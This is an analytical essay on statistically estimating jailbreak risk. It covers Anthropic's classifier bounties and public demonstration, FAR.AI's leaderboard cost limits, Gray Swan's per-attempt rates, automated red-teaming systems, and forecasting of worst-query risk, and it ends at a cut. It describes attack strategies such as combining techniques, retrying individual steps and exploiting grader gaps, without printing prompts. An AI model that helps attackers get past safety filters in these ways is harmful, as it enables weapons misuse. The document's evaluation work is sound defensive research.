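Nobody can yet measure the tail of jailbreak severity well, but researchers can check a campaign's worst result more directly by letting more people attack and seeing whether they find something worse. Anthropic has done this repeatedly with its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen what users send to a model and what the model writes back. Attackers found no universal jailbreak in an early bounty programme, one in a public demonstration that followed, and four in a later campaign against filters of the same general design.

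### The bounty and the public demonstration

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained the filters on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours attacking it, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

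Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for one technique that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all of them. The paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that reliably gets highly detailed answers to the vast majority of queries in a domain. An answer counted toward payment if an automated grader scored it at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in total.

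None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but none had more than five answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. One report seemed to show a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a bug in how they had deployed the filters and didn't count it. Excluding it is reasonable for judging the classifiers, although a real attacker could exploit a deployment bug too.

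Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, because a technique that works on only some of the questions also reveals a worrying gap. The paper's data support this. Four reports contained answers to even the most resistant question that met the half-detail threshold, so between them the participants had obtained answers to all ten questions. Someone with all their techniques would not have needed a universal jailbreak.

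On February 3, 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public demonstration with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the company's website, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close, while the other two had used techniques too specific to qualify. It had offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak, and it paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

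People will judge the filters differently depending on which red-teaming campaign they remember. The paper's abstract still says that no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak, whereas Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the same generation of filters came close to that result, with one universal jailbreak found.

### Four systems in the 2026 paper

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a rebuilt version of the older design, which checks prompts and answers separately, with three newer ones. One of these, the "exchange" classifier, reads each answer together with its prompt. The other two, which use less compute, screen all traffic lightly and send only suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter.

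Red-teamers again tried to get answers to eight questions, for a top reward of $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign. The researchers call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
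| Older design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, which had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, at about 0.005 per thousand queries compared with 0.019 for the older design. They found no universal jailbreak in 198,000 queries, but the campaign was short, so this is only weak evidence that the production system is more resistant to universal jailbreaks. At the older design's rate per query, that many queries would be expected to produce 1.1 universal jailbreaks, and would produce none about 32% of the time.

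The statistical evidence is stronger for the two-stage system. At the older design's rate, 569,000 queries would produce about 3.3 universal jailbreaks, and the chance of finding none would be only 4%. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty missed them because of who took part, not because it had too few queries.

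### What the record formula predicts

If each hour counts as a trial, the bounty had n = 4,720 trials and the demonstration had m = 3,700. The record formula, m/(n + m), gives the demonstration a 44% chance of finding something worse than the bounty had found. The ends of the 90% interval for the bounty's hours give chances of 33% and 53%. People are probably closer to exchangeable than hours are, and counting each person as a trial raises the chance to 339/(183 + 339), or 65%.

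Attackers in the demonstration did find something worse, which is consistent with the formula. But this is a weak test, because a forecast of 44% is compatible with either outcome. If each hour in the demonstration had been worth three hours in the bounty, the forecast would have been 70%, and the result favours that hypothesis over the original one by a factor of only 1.6.

Still, the 44% figure would have been useful in January 2025. Someone who read that thousands of hours of attacks had produced no universal jailbreak could easily have thought that another few thousand hours were very unlikely to produce one. By the same calculation, the 1,736 hours of attacks on the production system would justify 95% confidence that nothing worse turns up in the next 91 hours of similar attacks, which a dozen people could complete in a day.

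### Why the comparison is imperfect

Almost everything else changed between the bounty and the demonstration.

The prototype in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for a usable product. Anthropic had since rebuilt the system so that it added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Blocking jailbreaks is much easier for a filter that refuses nearly half of ordinary traffic, so the universal jailbreak may have appeared because the rebuilt filters were looser.

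Participants also got better feedback in the demonstration, where they learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough. In the bounty, most could submit once, learn which answers had passed, and try one more time. The bounty had ten questions on four kinds of weapon, and the demonstration had eight on one kind. Anthropic chose the bounty's participants for their experience and judgment, while anyone could join the demonstration. Every good report in the bounty earned money, but the demonstration's advertised prizes went only to whoever was first.

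Some of these changes helped the attackers and others may have hurt them, and nobody can separate their effects from that of the 3,700 extra hours. The 2026 campaigns have the same problem. For the two-stage and production systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions, and gave participants practice questions with their grading criteria. A cleaner test of the formula would keep the filters, questions and rewards fixed, split the attackers into two groups at random, repeat this over many campaigns, and count how often the second group beat the first.

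### Attackers learn

Even that test would only show what happens when later attackers resemble earlier ones. After a model's release they often differ, partly because attackers learn from their failures.

The timing of the wins in the demonstration hints at this. All four winners finished in the last two of the seven days. If each had been equally likely to finish on any day, the chance of that would be (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%. Even if half of all the effort came in those two days, the chance would be only about 6%. Part of the explanation is that participants had to pass the levels in order, which takes time, and that Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day. But participants still working on day six had also learned a great deal since day one.

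Learning weakens what a clean campaign can prove. Suppose the chance of success per hour is not constant but rises in proportion to the hours already spent, reaching r after n hours. The expected number of successes so far is then r·n/2, where a constant rate would give r·n. For a clean run to have a 5% chance, this number must be about 3, so the 95% limit on the current rate is

r ≈ 6/n

This is twice the rule-of-three limit. If the rate rises with the square of the time spent, the limit is three times as high.

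The record formula also changes if the discovery rate rises in proportion to time. The chance of having found the worst case then grows with the square of the hours, so the chance that it falls in the last m hours, after n earlier ones, is 1 − (n/(n + m))². For 4,720 hours followed by 3,700, that is 69% instead of 44%. This assumes that the later group starts with everything the earlier one learned. Separate teams usually don't, but attackers who publish their methods make this nearly true.

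### Residual risk in software testing

Software testers ran into this problem earlier, and with far more data. In fuzzing, a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. However long it runs without finding a bug, there is some chance that the next input will trigger one. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) calls this chance the residual risk. It cannot be larger than the discovery probability, which is the chance that the next input triggers a new bug or reaches a part of the program that no earlier input reached.

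The usual estimate of the discovery probability, which comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the number of parts of the program that exactly one input has reached, divided by the total number of inputs. If four parts have been reached only once after 1,000 inputs, the estimate is 0.4%. The reasoning is that the number of things seen once is a good guide to how many have not been seen at all.

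This works for "blackbox" fuzzers, which generate each input without regard to the results of earlier ones. Most modern fuzzers are "greybox", meaning that when an input reaches new code, the tool keeps it and makes variations on it, much as a red-teamer does with a prompt that nearly worked. Böhme's earlier framework, *STADS* (2018), had reported good estimates even for a popular greybox fuzzer. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that blackbox estimators systematically and substantially understate the risk for these tools, because the probability of finding a particular error rises as the tool adapts. An engineer who trusts those estimators may stop the campaign orders of magnitude too early. The paper calls this problem adaptive bias and proposes estimators that account for it.

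The estimate can also be too high. Lee and Böhme point out that one input may reach a thousand new parts of a program at once. In their example, the hundredth input does this, and the estimated probability jumps to an impossible 10.21. They instead count the inputs that reached any part no other input did, rather than the parts themselves, which gives 0.03. On real programs, this cut the typical error to a fifth.

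Developers could use the method in red-teaming campaigns if they recorded which technique produced each success. If 100 successful jailbreaks included 20 techniques that appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next success would use a new technique would be about 20%. Given what Böhme and colleagues found, this estimate would probably be too low for attackers who learn. It also wouldn't indicate how severe the new technique would be.

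### Attackers become more capable

A released model can stay the same for months while the tools for attacking it improve. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by having language models attack each other.

Researchers fine-tuned 22 open-weight models to remove their refusals, so they would act as attackers, and tested them against 29 target models in more than 600 pairings. Each attacker used up to four automated methods that imitate human red-teamers. It made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. The researchers measured capability by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

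An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score, with a correlation above 0.84. Against a given target, what mattered was the gap between the two models. Panfilov and colleagues define the gap as the logit of the attacker's score minus the logit of the target's, and their median fit across targets is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

An attacker equal to its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. When the target was far ahead of the attacker, with a gap below −3.5, no success rate exceeded 20%.

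The next table applies this line to a target that scores 80% and never changes.

| Attacker's score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 62% (about the strongest attacker in the study) | 9% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 89.8% (the researchers' assumption for a human) | 64% |

A campaign run by the attacker in the second row would make the target look fairly safe, but an attacker as capable as the target would succeed more than three times as often. The researchers also conclude that human red-teaming should find less and less as models improve, because human skill is roughly fixed. By the same line, the human in the table would succeed on only 11% of requests against a target scoring 95%. A developer that relied on human testers would then see fewer successful attacks on each new model, whether or not the models had become safer against the strongest available attackers.

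Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than the fit predicted from their scores, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. They also note that people reuse an exploit from one task on the next, while most of the automated methods do not. The study measured how often attacks succeed on a benchmark, so the fitted line does not estimate how severe they are.

Automated attackers have since become much better than the ones in that study. In November, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) described Anvil, a red-teaming system that Anthropic built on Claude. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than human testers had in 23 of 24 biosecurity test settings, and tied with them in the other. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that this took 48 hours. One earlier bounty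 for human testers on a biosecurity classifier took 430 hours over more than seven weeks and produced a high-severity jailbreak for one of eight questions.

In another test reported by 智东西, Anvil found its first substantial leak of information about a model's reasoning after 435 requests, while human experts had needed about 102,200. If Anvil's requests had been only as likely to succeed as the experts', it would have had about a 0.4% chance of succeeding that soon. The number of requests in a human campaign is almost useless for predicting how soon an attacker like Anvil would succeed.

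### Whether strong testers overstate the risk

However, the worst jailbreak found in red-teaming may overstate the everyday risk. Red-teamers search for the worst case deliberately, with money at stake and more help than a criminal would get, so they may find something far worse than an ordinary attacker would.

Anthropic makes a version of this argument about its demonstration. A real attacker has no grader and can check a set of instructions only by trying to follow them. In deployment, Anthropic would also watch for accounts that repeatedly trigger the filters, and could fix any weakness it learned of. It left the filters unchanged for the whole week of the demonstration.

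The record formula can account for this. Suppose an hour of expert testing equals ten hours of testing by an ordinary attacker. The bounty's 4,720 hours then count as 47,200, and the chance that another 3,700 ordinary hours would beat its worst result drops from 44% to 7%. Hiring good testers therefore helps, but attackers spend many more than 3,700 hours on a popular model, and a million ordinary hours would still have a 95% chance of beating the bounty's result.

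The reply also holds only as long as attackers have ordinary skills and no access to experts' jailbreaks. Once an expert publishes a jailbreak that took weeks of skilled work, anyone can copy it. Some later attackers are also experts themselves. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that government red-teamers found vulnerabilities in its classifiers both before and after deployment.

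A directed search also finds only the kind of jailbreak it targets. In the 2025 bounty, participants earned nothing extra for answers with more than half the detail an unguarded model would give, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced more powerful attacks. They also found that the most successful reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than they looked. So the best-scoring jailbreak may not have been the most harmful one participants found, let alone the most harmful one they could have found.

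Even jailbreaks that get past the filters vary a good deal in how useful they are. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of very hard science questions. The model normally answered 74.2% of them correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The researchers expect that attackers can probably develop new methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

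## What finding no universal jailbreak shows: FAR.AI's 2026 leaderboard

In Anthropic's campaigns, people found no universal jailbreaks for some systems. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that Gleave heads, has tried to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to find one, even when testers have found none. In July 2026 it made such estimates for four leading models, attacking each with the same collection of jailbreaks.

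### How the test worked

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started from 67 known jailbreak techniques, most adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques combine in more than 100 million ways. The researchers ran 1,500 of these combinations against each model. They drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

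The candidates had to get answers to 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every test in full would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each candidate on 8 requests per domain. Candidates that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 others, and those that did so again went on to all 72. A candidate that succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's 72 requests counted as a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, puts the total at several hundred thousand prompts.

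| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-chosen candidates | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000 |

For Grok and Gemini, the cost is FAR.AI's spending on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5, this comes to $58 per jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, so the announcement overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough to get harmful information from the model in every domain.

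Expertise made a large difference. FAR.AI describes the increase as roughly tenfold, but the expert also needed only half as many candidates. The success rate per candidate rose about 12-fold for Grok, from 6.3% to 77%, and about 26-fold for Gemini, from 1.8% to 46%.

### Where the $14,000 comes from

A simple calculation gives the general idea. Suppose testers try N candidates at a cost of c dollars each, and all of them fail. By the rule of three, the testers can be 95% confident that at most about 3/N of such candidates work. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need at least N/3 candidates, on average, to find one that does:

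expected cost of a first success ≥ c·N/3

But c·N is what the testers spent, so the limit is always a third of their budget. Testers who spend twice as much can report a limit twice as high, even if the model hasn't changed.

FAR.AI's formula is more detailed:

cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried before a success × correction for overlap

It assumes an attacker who tries each candidate on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests each of the rest on 103 requests in total. (The attacker needs 103 requests to have an 80% chance of recognising a candidate that works 85% of the time and at most a 5% chance of accepting one that works only 75% of the time.) When no candidate has worked, the third term is infinite, so Timm and colleagues replace the number of successes with 3, which gives N/3 candidates, as in the simple version.

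The technical report gives the resulting limit as $14,200, but there are reasons to doubt it. The same figure appears for all five domains of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and for the biology domain of Grok and Gemini, although the price per query depends on the model. The figure is also the same whether the attacker screens candidates on 8 requests first or runs every candidate on all 103. In the domains where the researchers found universal jailbreaks, screening cut the estimated cost by a factor of roughly 5 to 11. If nearly every candidate fails the screen, an attacker who uses it pays for 8 queries per candidate instead of 103, and the limit drops from $14,200 to about $1,100.

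FAR.AI's spending supports the same conclusion. The whole random search on Gemini, across all domains, cost about $5,000 (eighteen jailbreaks at $278 each). A third of that is under $1,700, but the published limit for Gemini in biology is $14,200, and Timm and colleagues don't explain the difference. For an attacker who screens, a limit between $1,000 and $2,000 seems easier to defend.

The limit applies to the average amount attackers must spend, so a lucky attacker could spend much less. The report states with 95% confidence that an attacker "will have to spend at least" $14,200. But if the true average were exactly $14,200, half of attackers would succeed for less than $9,800, and one in ten for less than $1,500.

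The announcement's headline figure, a spread of more than a hundredfold between models, compares this limit with an average calculated differently. Using the wasteful attacker for every model is fairer. By that measure, the limit is 15 to 20 times the cost of jailbreaking Grok in the domains where it was jailbroken, but only 2.3 times the $6,200 cost of jailbreaking Gemini in cyber. The real gap may be far wider, because a test of this size can't measure a cost above the limit, however strong the model is.

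The counts are much better evidence that the models differ. If 1.8% of random candidates worked on Fable 5, as on Gemini, the chance that 1,000 independent draws would all fail would be about 1 in 77 million.

### How many working jailbreaks could remain

Zero successes in 1,000 random draws limit the share of working combinations to about 0.3%. But the techniques combine in more than 100 million ways, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The test therefore doesn't rule out hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks for Fable 5, all built from techniques FAR.AI already had.

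The expert-chosen candidates probably lower that limit. If the expert's choices were 12 to 26 times as likely to work on Fable 5 as random ones, as they were on Grok and Gemini, then 500 of them count as 6,000 to 13,000 random draws, and the limit falls to between 0.02% and 0.04%. But nobody can check the multiplier on a model where nothing worked, and a developer that has patched the best-known techniques may have removed most of the expert's advantage.

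Some working jailbreaks may also have failed the grading. Three automated graders scored every answer, and an answer counted only if all three accepted it. Members of FAR.AI's team checked a sample of 600 answers and found that the graders had missed 24% of the harmful ones, and 33% in biology. If a jailbreak got harmful answers to all 72 biology requests and the graders missed a third of them at random, it would score about 67% and probably miss the 75% threshold. This may partly explain why no candidate was universal for Grok or Gemini in biology. It can't be the whole reason, since ten of the expert's candidates passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

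Missed answers are less of a worry for the strongest models. The team also checked 100 random answers each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and, after a second review, found no harmful ones. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still had no universal jailbreaks when Timm and colleagues varied the threshold between 60% and 90%.

The graders checked whether an answer was specific, relevant and detailed, but the researchers didn't directly assess whether it was accurate or how much it would help an attacker. So the leaderboard counts jailbreaks but doesn't measure how severe they are. Grok's 63 jailbreaks could all be mild, and one on Fable 5 could be worse than any of them.

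### Why recombined attacks are not independent trials

Counting the several hundred thousand prompts, rather than the 1,500 candidates, overstates the size of the test. The first round alone used 240,000 prompts, because it tried each candidate with 40 requests on each of four models. The 40 prompts that use the same candidate on the same model tend to succeed or fail together, so once the first few have failed, the rest add little.

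Statisticians have a measure for this, the extremal index θ. It comes from the study of sequences such as daily temperatures, in which extreme values arrive in clusters. If heatwaves last five days on average, 100 very hot days amount to only about 20 separate events, and θ is about 1/5. In general, θ is roughly one over the average size of a cluster of extreme results. If F(x) is the chance that a single result is at or below a high level x, then for n dependent results

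chance that the maximum is at or below x ≈ F(x)^(n·θ)

With independent results, θ is 1 and the power is n. With clusters, the maximum behaves as if there had been only n·θ results.

For example, suppose testers run 100 copies of each of 3,000 unrelated attacks, for 300,000 prompts. If every copy gets the same score as its original, the copies can't raise the highest score. Here θ is 0.01, and the 300,000 prompts give as much information about the maximum as 3,000 independent ones. If none succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success share is 0.1%, 100 times the 0.001% limit that 300,000 independent prompts would give.

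That value of θ is about right for FAR.AI's first round, where each candidate accounts for 160 prompts across the four models.

The candidates also resemble each other, because all 1,500 build on 23 core techniques, with about 65 candidates for each. If all the candidates built on one core technique succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 23 trials, and 23 failures only limit the success share to 12%. FAR.AI's data rule out this extreme case. The random and expert-chosen candidates both covered the 23 core techniques evenly, so the jump from 6.3% to 77% on Grok must come from what the expert added to those techniques.

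Failures can also share a cause on the defender's side. When the researchers sent Fable 5 the harmful requests with no jailbreak, Anthropic's systems blocked every one before the model began to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's systems blocked most of the biology and cyber requests but few of the others, which left the model to refuse those. If one filter stopped most of the 1,500 candidate jailbreaks on Fable 5, those failures are mostly repeated evidence about that filter, and many of the candidates might work for an attacker who got past it.

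The researchers drew the 1,000 random candidates independently, so 0.3% is a fair upper limit on the share of FAR.AI's own combinations that work, however much they overlap. The overlap becomes a problem when someone uses the result to predict whether attacks made from other ingredients would work.

Suppose a campaign of 300,000 prompts is followed by 3,000 new ones. If the new prompts cluster in the same way as the old ones, the clustering cancels out of the record formula, m/(n + m), and the chance of a new maximum is about 1%. But if the new prompts are 3,000 unrelated new ideas and θ was 0.01 for the old ones, the old campaign counts as only 3,000 trials, and the chance is 50%.

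FAR.AI corrects for overlap only among successful candidates. It raises the estimated cost when a model's successes share most of their techniques, reasoning that they amount to fewer distinct weaknesses. This correction doesn't apply to a model with no successes. Overlap among failures should lower the cost that testers can guarantee against new kinds of attack, because similar failures provide less information. If the failed candidates came in clusters of ten similar attempts, a limit of $14,200 would shrink to $1,420.

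### Attacks outside the test

FAR.AI left out the methods most likely to break a strong model. It tested only static attacks, which the researchers fixed in advance and didn't change in response to the model's answers. Because of the cost, they excluded attacks that adapt to the target, though they noted that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static ones stop making progress. FAR.AI also deliberately held some attacks back, according to the announcement. In an interview described in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave says explicitly that this was not meant to be the hardest possible test. The dollar figures also assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

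Expert teams had broken some of the models that scored zero. According to Penligent, a security company, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 records that AISI, the British government's testing body, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. These jailbreaks kept working through long tasks with tools. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the ones AISI had reported, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. FAR.AI's later zero for GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with these findings, because a skilled team could still find a new jailbreak within a day even if the developer has fixed every one it knows of and the model resists every static attack in a public collection.

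GPT-5.5 also scored zero on FAR.AI's test. But AISI had earlier found a universal jailbreak for that model that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI may have fixed that weakness before FAR.AI tested the model, but a zero on the leaderboard is still weak evidence that experts would fail.

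For Claude Fable 5, the evidence is less clear. 0DIN, which buys jailbreaks from researchers, ran its catalogue against the model in June. *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 11 jailbreaks worked before Anthropic suspended access, which cut the test short. The same catalogue had produced 91 working jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8, another model on which FAR.AI found nothing universal. Both results can be right, since a jailbreak can work on some requests and fall far short of 75%. FAR.AI also tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after Anthropic had added a new classifier. Nobody appears to have published a confirmed universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in the form that FAR.AI tested.

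Past experience is still a reason to expect a universal jailbreak. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, whose team had worked with most of the leading developers, reported a 100% success rate across frontier models, although the attacks had become much harder. How much harm a universal jailbreak would do depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself.

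### Gray Swan's chance of a break in one attempt

The leaderboard can't rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, because both have a count of zero. Gray Swan avoids this problem by reporting how often a single attempt succeeds, which is rarely zero. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests 54 models with jailbreaks meant to get help with chemical or biological weapons. The attacks come from public competitions, where people adapt to the model they are attacking. The next table also shows the chance that at least one of 50 attempts would succeed if the attempts were independent.

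| Model (November 2026) | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

The relative differences between models look much smaller after 50 attempts than after one. Gemini 4 Neon breaks four times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra on a single chemical attempt, but less than twice as often over 50.

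Attempts are no more independent here than in FAR.AI's test, so the single-attempt rate of 1.4% doesn't determine the chance of success over many attempts. Suppose attempts succeed 14% of the time on one chemical request in ten and never on the other nine. The average is still 1.4%, but someone who makes 50 attempts at one randomly chosen request has about a 10% chance of success, instead of the 51% that independent attempts would give. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, can do better than 51%.

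A break on Gray Swan's tracker also gives an attacker less than a universal jailbreak would. At 1.4% per attempt, an attacker needs about 71 attempts on average to get one harmful answer. A project that needs 50 such answers would take about 3,600 attempts if the attacker can retry each step separately. A script could do this unless the developer notices and closes the account. If any failure forces the attacker to restart the project, the expected number of attempts has more than 90 digits. OpenAI's argument that effort rises exponentially without a universal jailbreak fits this second case. So the protection a developer gets from having no universal jailbreak depends heavily on whether it stops attackers from retrying individual steps.

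## Forecasting beyond the worst query tested: Anthropic's 2025 experiment and its successors

A campaign that reports only its worst result, or a count of zero harmful answers, leaves out how close each failed query came to working. One failed query might get a harmful answer once in 100 tries and another once in a billion. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used the failed queries that came closest to working to forecast how dangerous the worst query would be in a sample up to a thousand times larger.

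### From ten near misses to a forecast

The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, which measures how reliably the query works. It mainly forecasts the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The forecast is the level that only one query in n exceeds, as with the typical maximum for severity scores.

1. Draw m test queries from a fixed source and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
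2. Convert each p to a score ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A probability of 1% becomes −1.53, 50% becomes 0.37 and 99% becomes 4.6.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate that a fraction i/(m + 1) of all possible queries score above the i-th highest.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through these ten points by least squares, where S is the fraction of queries that score above ψ.
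5. To forecast the worst of n queries, set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert this score back to a probability.

(The paper prints the formula in step 5 with the wrong sign in front of b. It also doesn't state the fractions in step 3, which Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, inferred from one of its graphs.)

A straight line here means that the scores have an exponential-type tail. Jones and colleagues therefore assume that ξ is zero on the transformed scale, and so avoid the unstable estimates of tail shape that Zhou ran into. They expect a straight line by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls roughly linearly as the logarithm of computing power rises. Drawing more queries and keeping the best is also a kind of optimization, so it might follow a similar law. The analogy is loose, and the case for the method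 depends mostly on how well it predicts.

Suppose testers measure 1,000 queries and the ten highest elicitation probabilities, invented for this example, are 2%, 0.9%, 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.4%, 0.35%, 0.3%, 0.25%, 0.2% and 0.18%. The scores run from −1.36 down to −1.84, and the fitted line has a = −4.91 and b = −13.65. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so the forecast score is (11.51 − 13.65)/4.91 = −0.44, which converts to a probability of 21%.

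| Number of queries | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 8.4% |
| 100,000 | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 38% |

No query in the test worked more than one time in 50, but the developer should expect the most effective of 100,000 queries to work about one time in five. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by about 0.63, where p is the forecast success rate of the most effective query, so p approaches 100% without passing it.

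The line depends on only ten points, so it's sensitive to each one. If the best query had worked 1% of the time instead of 2%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have dropped from 21% to 13%.

Jones and colleagues forecast two other quantities from the fitted tail. The behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one query in 5 million would work more than half the time. The aggregate risk is the chance of getting at least one harmful answer when each of n queries is tried once. It can be high even if no single query looks dangerous. With 10,000 queries that each work one time in 2,000, the aggregate risk is 99.3%.

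### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract a particular piece of information. The researchers removed queries that contained the key word of the answer. They tested the remaining queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not been through safety training.

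Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would produce one specific sentence containing the information. This takes a single pass through the model, whereas sampling enough answers to so many queries would have taken too much computation. They split the queries into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They then forecast the probability for the worst query in the larger set and compared the forecast with the true value.

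Their baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test set, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −log p, so it extrapolated from ordinary queries as well as the riskiest ones. The table gives each method's mean error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
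|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, all settings | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, 100 test queries | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Adding test queries improved the line fit's forecasts much more than the baseline's, presumably because the ten highest scores then lie further out in the tail. Underestimating the worst-query risk is the dangerous mistake, and the line fit made it in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

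Across all settings, 72% of the line-fit forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The mean error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The average absolute error was still below two percentage points, because most of the probabilities were tiny.

The paper's introduction gives a higher success rate of 86%, but only for forecasts from 900 test queries to 90,000. The 72% also includes forecasts from as few as 100 test queries, which were much less accurate. The 86% comes from fewer trials, because each trial needs 90,900 of the 100,000 queries available for each substance.

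A smaller experiment came closer to real jailbreaking and included the most useful comparison for judging a red-teaming campaign. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 when harmful answers were very rare, and checked whether each answer contained a keyword for the substance. They used 10,000 queries in total and excluded substances for which an early sample already included a query that worked at least half the time. The line fit's mean error for worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability in the test set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3.

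The gap was wider in the cases that mattered most, where no test query worked more than half the time but a deployment query did. There, the test maximum was off by a factor of 5.4 and the line fit by a factor of 1.4. The line fit correctly predicted a value above 50% in 75% of these cases.

Testers can also use these forecasts to decide how to spend a budget. Jones and colleagues asked whether a red-teamer should generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with a better, more expensive one. The forecast picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. It was right 79% of the time when the options differed by more than a factor of 100.

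### Probability has a ceiling and severity doesn't
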